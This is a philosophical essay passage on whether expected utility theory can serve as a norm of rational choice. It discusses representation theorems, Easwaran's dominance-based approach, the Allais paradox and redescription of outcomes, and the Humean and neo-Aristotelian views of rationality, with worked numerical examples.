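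Economists have not always treated expected utility theory as advice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not present their axioms as norms. Some historians think economists began to do so mainly after Allais presented his choices at a conference in Paris in 1952, when the theory was failing as a description of behaviour. Others reply that the debate was older. Samuelson, who had fiercely criticised the theory as a description, was defending it as a norm before the conference. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, reviews this history and finds that none of the usual reasons for calling the theory normative is adequate. For instance, if the axioms define what it is to be rational, they do not yet prescribe being rational, just as the rules of chess define a legal move without giving anybody a reason to play.

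### From the axioms to the rule

Many philosophers have hoped that representation theorems would supply the missing reason. Meacham and Weisberg set out the argument roughly like this:

1. Our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.
2. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with credences that obey the laws of probability.
3. So we ought to maximise expected utility and have credences that obey the laws of probability.

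Anyone who thinks Allais's choices are rational will reject the first premise. But even if we accept it, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show only that we ought to have preferences that somebody *could represent* as maximising expected utility. Suppose that, given what Jones really believes and desires, drinking the whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility, but he pours it down the sink. If all his preferences match those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility, he has still done everything the first premise requires.

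The argument needs a further premise to close the gap, which Meacham and Weisberg call *Representation Accuracy*: if we can represent someone's preferences by a unique probability function and utility function, those functions describe her actual credences and utilities. If this premise is true, Jones is impossible, because anyone with a puritan's preferences has a puritan's desires.

This premise has the same problem as using the theorem to say what utilities are. It has no support as an empirical claim, and treating it as a definition makes the conclusion trivial, because anyone who has utilities in the defined sense automatically maximises expected utility, and the rule doesn't apply to anyone else.

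Savage's theorem gives each drink the same utility whether Nora's team wins or loses. The argument would therefore also imply that she is irrational if she cares less about her drink after a win, which is hard to believe.

A constructivist might settle for the conclusion that we ought to act *as if* we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only restates the first premise, so the theorem adds nothing to the argument. They are right about the theorem, but the constructivist never thought maximising utility involved more than acting this way. He loses only the hope that mathematics would justify the rule, and its justification now depends on how well he can defend each axiom.

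### Christensen's and Zynda's repairs

The philosopher David Christensen tried to replace Representation Accuracy with a norm. Under his principle of *Informed Preference*, if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. Someone's credences could fail to match her preferences, but that would be irrational. Christensen then argues that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that our credences ought to match our preferences, and that only one probability function matches them, so our credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

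According to Meacham and Weisberg, the last step trades on an ambiguity. Only one *probability function* matches the preferences, but many other functions match them too. One example replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 and gives certainties an infinite value:

| Probability | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New credence | −1 | −0.57 | 0 | 1.33 |

These numbers break every law of probability, since some are negative, they have no upper limit, and they don't add up properly. But they rank propositions in the same order as before. If Nora had them, she would still prefer to stake a prize on the proposition she was more confident of, as Informed Preference requires.

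Zynda avoids this problem, because on his view only the order of a person's credences is real. The laws of probability then make no sense as norms, since they apply to numbers. But the statistician Bruno de Finetti had stated similar requirements for an ordering. A person must consider a tautology more likely than a contradiction, and must consider nothing more likely than the tautology or less likely than the contradiction. The third requirement is a version of the addition rule. If Nora thinks the grey horse is more likely to win a race than the black one, she must also think that "grey or brown" is more likely to win than "black or brown".

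Preferences that satisfy the usual axioms guarantee such an ordering. But if only the order within one person's mind is real, we can't say that Nora is more confident of rain than Ann is. That makes it hard to explain why Nora agrees that it will rain and Ann doesn't.

One could keep numerical credences and use Christensen's principle to argue only for de Finetti's requirements. Meacham and Weisberg find this unconvincing for a different reason, which is that an argument's premises should be more plausible than its conclusion. The rule about the horses is already more plausible than the axioms of preference, some of which are rather awkward, so the argument would persuade few people who doubted the rule.

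Both repairs address credences but not how to combine utilities. A similar repair for utilities would need a norm that links strengths of desire to preferences among gambles. If the norm only required people to prefer outcomes they desire more, Bob would satisfy it despite his caution. A norm strong enough to rule out his caution would have to require averaging, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

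### Is the rule safer without real utilities?

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) thinks that people who want advice from decision theory should not be realists about credences and utilities. For normative purposes, he thinks we need the behaviouristic interpretation, on which credences and utilities merely represent preferences. He thinks the mentalistic interpretation, on which they are psychologically real, is better for describing people.

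Bob's caution shows why this may be right. On the behaviouristic interpretation, the rule requires only that his preferences satisfy the axioms. We can defend the axioms one at a time, for example by arguing that he should ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. The theorem then ensures that he counts as maximising expected utility, so we don't also have to justify taking averages. On the mentalistic interpretation we do, and we can't do it by appealing to the axioms. To reject Okasha's conclusion, a realist needs an argument for averaging that doesn't start from preferences.

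The oldest such argument appeals to the long run. By the laws of large numbers, if someone makes a long enough series of independent choices, the average utility she gets is very likely to be close to the average expected utility of the options she chose. So if she keeps choosing options with lower expected utility, she will very probably end up worse off.

Easwaran gives two objections. First, the argument justifies each choice because it belongs to a good series, but a good series can contain bad choices. Second, nobody makes infinitely many choices, and in a finite series there is no certainty. Suppose a gamble has a 99 per cent chance of gaining one unit of utility and a 1 per cent chance of losing a thousand. Its expected utility is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. If Ann takes it fifty times, her expected total is about −450, but the chance that she never loses is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, so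 she will probably do better than someone who refuses every time.

So we can't just tell Ann to choose whichever series will probably turn out better. We want to warn her that a 40 per cent chance of at least one huge loss outweighs a 60 per cent chance of a small gain. But that requires a rule for weighing chances against amounts, which is what we were looking for.

### Starting from dominance

Easwaran takes credences and utilities as given and uses them to work out what a person ought to prefer. He starts with dominance, the principle that she ought to prefer one act to another if it turns out better in every possible state. Dominance settles very few choices, so he adds conditions under which she ought to be indifferent between two acts. If she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C.

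A simple case shows how this can lead to expected utility. Suppose a fair coin determines how much utility Nora gets from each act:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 8 | 1 |
| Act B | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Act C | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor C dominates the other. But suppose that moving utility from one state to an equally likely one makes no difference. Moving 3.5 units from heads to tails turns A into B, so Nora should be indifferent between A and B. B is better than C whichever way the coin lands, so she should prefer A to C. Expected utility gives the same ranking, with 4.5 for A and 4 for C.

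At each stage, Easwaran checks that no new indifference conflicts with a strict preference that the theory already requires. He can then show that the required preferences are consistent and transitive, which representation theorems assume. The theory can also leave some pairs of acts unranked, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood.

Dominance can sometimes rank acts when expected utility can't. Bernoulli's lottery, with its prizes in units of utility, has infinite expected utility, and so does a second lottery that pays one unit more on every outcome, but the second is still better by dominance.

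Bob won't accept the step from A to B. He thinks a unit matters more when it raises the worst result than when it raises the best, so he would gladly give up 3.5 units on heads to gain 3.5 on tails. Anyone who uses this step to call him irrational assumes what he denies. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* needs assumptions about as strong as those of the standard theory, and Easwaran doesn't claim to refute that theory.

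But the approach does make the disagreement precise. Bob can reject this one condition and keep a weaker one, which says that swapping the results of equally likely states makes no difference. Suppose act D gives 0 on heads and 7 on tails. If we swap the results of A, we get 1 on heads and 8 on tails, which is better than D in both states. So even Bob should prefer A to D. To show that Bob should also prefer A to C, a realist has to defend the stronger condition.

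### Advice from easy choices

A constructivist can also do better than telling people to be consistent. He can ask Nora about simple choices, work out a utility function from her answers, and apply it to choices too complicated to judge at a glance.

Suppose she is thinking about two business ventures that could each earn her up to £30,000. She finds £10,000 as good as a 60 per cent chance of £30,000, and £20,000 as good as an 85 per cent chance of it. If we set u(£0) = 0 and u(£30,000) = 1, then u(£10,000) = 0.6 and u(£20,000) = 0.85. The ventures have these chances:

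| | £0 | £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0.695 |
| Bookshop | 25% | 15% | 15% | 45% | 0.6675 |

The constructivist advises Nora to open the café, although the bookshop has the higher expected earnings (£18,000 against £16,000). This is real advice, since she had no preference between the ventures before the calculation. Her utility function can also restrict her choices in new situations, provided that her simple preferences stay fixed. This helps answer the objection, which Buchak discusses in her review of Bermúdez's book, that a utility function of this kind can't restrict such choices.

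But suppose she sees the result and still prefers the bookshop. She could give up that preference, or decide that £10,000 is only as good as a 45 per cent chance of £30,000. The café would then get 0.635 and the bookshop 0.645, making her preferences consistent again. The axioms don't determine which answer to change. Easwaran also points out that even if some of a person's preferences are enough to fix her utilities, it isn't obvious why those preferences should correct the others and not the other way round.

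The constructivist can answer that Nora should trust the judgements she understands best. She can compare £10,000 with one simple gamble more reliably than she can compare two ventures with four possible results each. This answer is sensible, and it requires no hidden quantity of utility. But it treats some of her preferences as better founded than others, and that difference doesn't appear in the utility function.

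Savage gave the most famous example of such a correction. When he first considered Allais's lotteries, he made the popular choices, taking the certain prize in the first pair and the smaller chance of the larger prize in the second. He then rearranged the lotteries by ticket number and set aside tickets 12 to 100, which make no difference to either choice. In both pairs, the other eleven tickets offer the same choice, between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. He preferred the certain million, so he kept his first choice and reversed his second. He felt that he had corrected an error.

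Savage didn't need to know his utility for a million dollars to do this. He used one simple preference and the sure-thing principle, his version of independence. Małecka reports that he valued the principle as a norm because it can guide people's decisions. But the example will persuade only those who agree that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant. Someone who values the certain million because *every* ticket wins it can reply that Savage has removed what she cares about.

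### Redescribing the outcomes

This person can also argue that her choices never violated independence, because winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than winning nothing when there was no guaranteed million to turn down.

Suppose that u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 0.8 and u($5 million) = 1, and that getting nothing and being disappointed has a utility of −2. In the first pair, the certain $1 million has a utility of 0.8, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.792. In the second pair, the 10% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.1, and the 11% chance of $1 million has one of 0.088. So Allais's choices now maximise expected utility.

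As with the polite guest, we can make any choices fit by distinguishing the options more finely. Broome's Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because heights frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing mountains to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse. These preferences form a cycle. Maurice can avoid it by distinguishing "staying at home after refusing Rome" from "staying at home after refusing the mountains". If he can draw such distinctions whenever he likes, transitivity and independence never rule out any choices.

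Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to dislike staying at home, Maurice's preferences are not cyclic. If it isn't, the two ways of staying at home count as the same, and his preferences are irrational. This gives the axioms content again, but we can no longer apply them without deciding which preferences are reasonable, so rationality requires more than consistency.

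The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends redescription differently. He thinks we should value an option by our best estimate of the utility it will bring, which he takes to be its expected utility. If someone cares about risk or disappointment, he thinks we should include this in her utilities for the outcomes instead of changing the rule for combining those utilities, as Buchak does.

These two proposals make different assumptions about utility. Broome can treat a utility function as a representation of preferences, because his limits come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Pettigrew's argument requires utility to be a real quantity, since otherwise there is nothing to estimate. But if utility is real, redescribing outcomes no longer makes the rule empty. In the example above, Allais's choices maximise expected utility only if getting nothing with disappointment is more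 than 1.2 units worse than getting nothing without it, a bigger gap than the one between nothing and five million dollars. Somebody who has the utilities in that example and makes Allais's choices, but would feel only a brief pang of regret, has made a mistake, even though we could invent numbers to fit her choices.

Redescription also makes Savage's constant acts harder for a constructivist to accept. One such act gives a person "nothing, after turning down a certain million" in every state. She must have preferences about this act even if she never had a million to turn down, and no real choice could reveal them.

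### Should rationality answer to preferences?

If we need to know which preferences are reasonable before we can apply the axioms, we might wonder why rationality should depend on preferences at all. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood thinks it shouldn't. He agrees that rational choices maximise the expectation of something. On the *neo-Humean* approach, this is utility, understood as a measure of the person's preferences, while on the *neo-Aristotelian* approach, which Wedgwood defends, it is a kind of objective goodness.

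Wedgwood tries to show that the neo-Humean approach fails on its own terms, rather than asking, as a critic might, what authority our preferences have over us, especially if we can resist them. He separates two main kinds of axiom. Structure axioms require a person to have complete preferences over an infinite domain of options. Coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence, require her preferences to fit together.

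Wedgwood argues that even ideally rational people don't satisfy the structure axioms. This is a serious problem for a constructivist, who thinks that having a utility function is nothing more than having preferences that satisfy all the axioms. It is less serious for a realist, because Nora's preferences could have real strengths that a utility function measures, even if she had too few preferences for a theorem to prove it.

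His criticism of the coherence axioms applies to both. He argues that if preferences are the kind of mental state that neo-Humeans must take them to be, rational people needn't satisfy even these axioms. We could guarantee that they do by redefining preference, for example by saying that Nora "prefers" whichever option she expects to bring more money. Her "preferences" would then be transitive, but they would have little to do with rational choice. She would have to pay any price for Bernoulli's lottery and could never sensibly buy insurance that cost more than its expected payout. We also wouldn't need utility, because money would already measure her preferences.

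According to Wedgwood, a better interpretation of preference makes the axioms plausible and keeps the connection with rational choice, but it is neo-Aristotelian. This interpretation may explain why preferences should be coherent, but it leaves open the old question about averaging. Someone might still reject Bernoulli's hypothesis and prefer a certain 50 units of good to an even chance of 100 or none. Wedgwood's argument against preferences doesn't show why that person is wrong, because he assumes that rational choice has roughly the form of maximising an expectation.

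The philosopher James Dreier, by contrast, hopes that decision theory can at least partly account for practical rationality, because he finds the Humean view very attractive. On that view, reason doesn't determine our ultimate ends. If so, a theory of rationality has to be largely about how our preferences fit together, which is what decision theory studies.

A Humean can also answer Broome by distinguishing two outcomes whenever the person prefers one to the other, without asking whether she ought to. The question is then whether Maurice minds staying at home more when he has refused the mountains. If he does, his preferences are coherent. If he doesn't, they form a cycle and he is irrational by his own standards. The axioms still rule out some preferences, but only because Maurice's preferences include attitudes that no choice could reveal. So only a Humean who takes preferences to be states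 of mind, rather than choices, can give this answer.

The two views also differ about people whose preferences are coherent. Suppose a man wants above all to own a number of dollars divisible by 217. He admits that this goal is worthless, but he consistently gives up his friends and his health for it. A Humean has to say that his choices are rational, even if they are sad. Wedgwood can say that the man's choices are irrational, because he gives up things he believes are good for something he believes is worthless.
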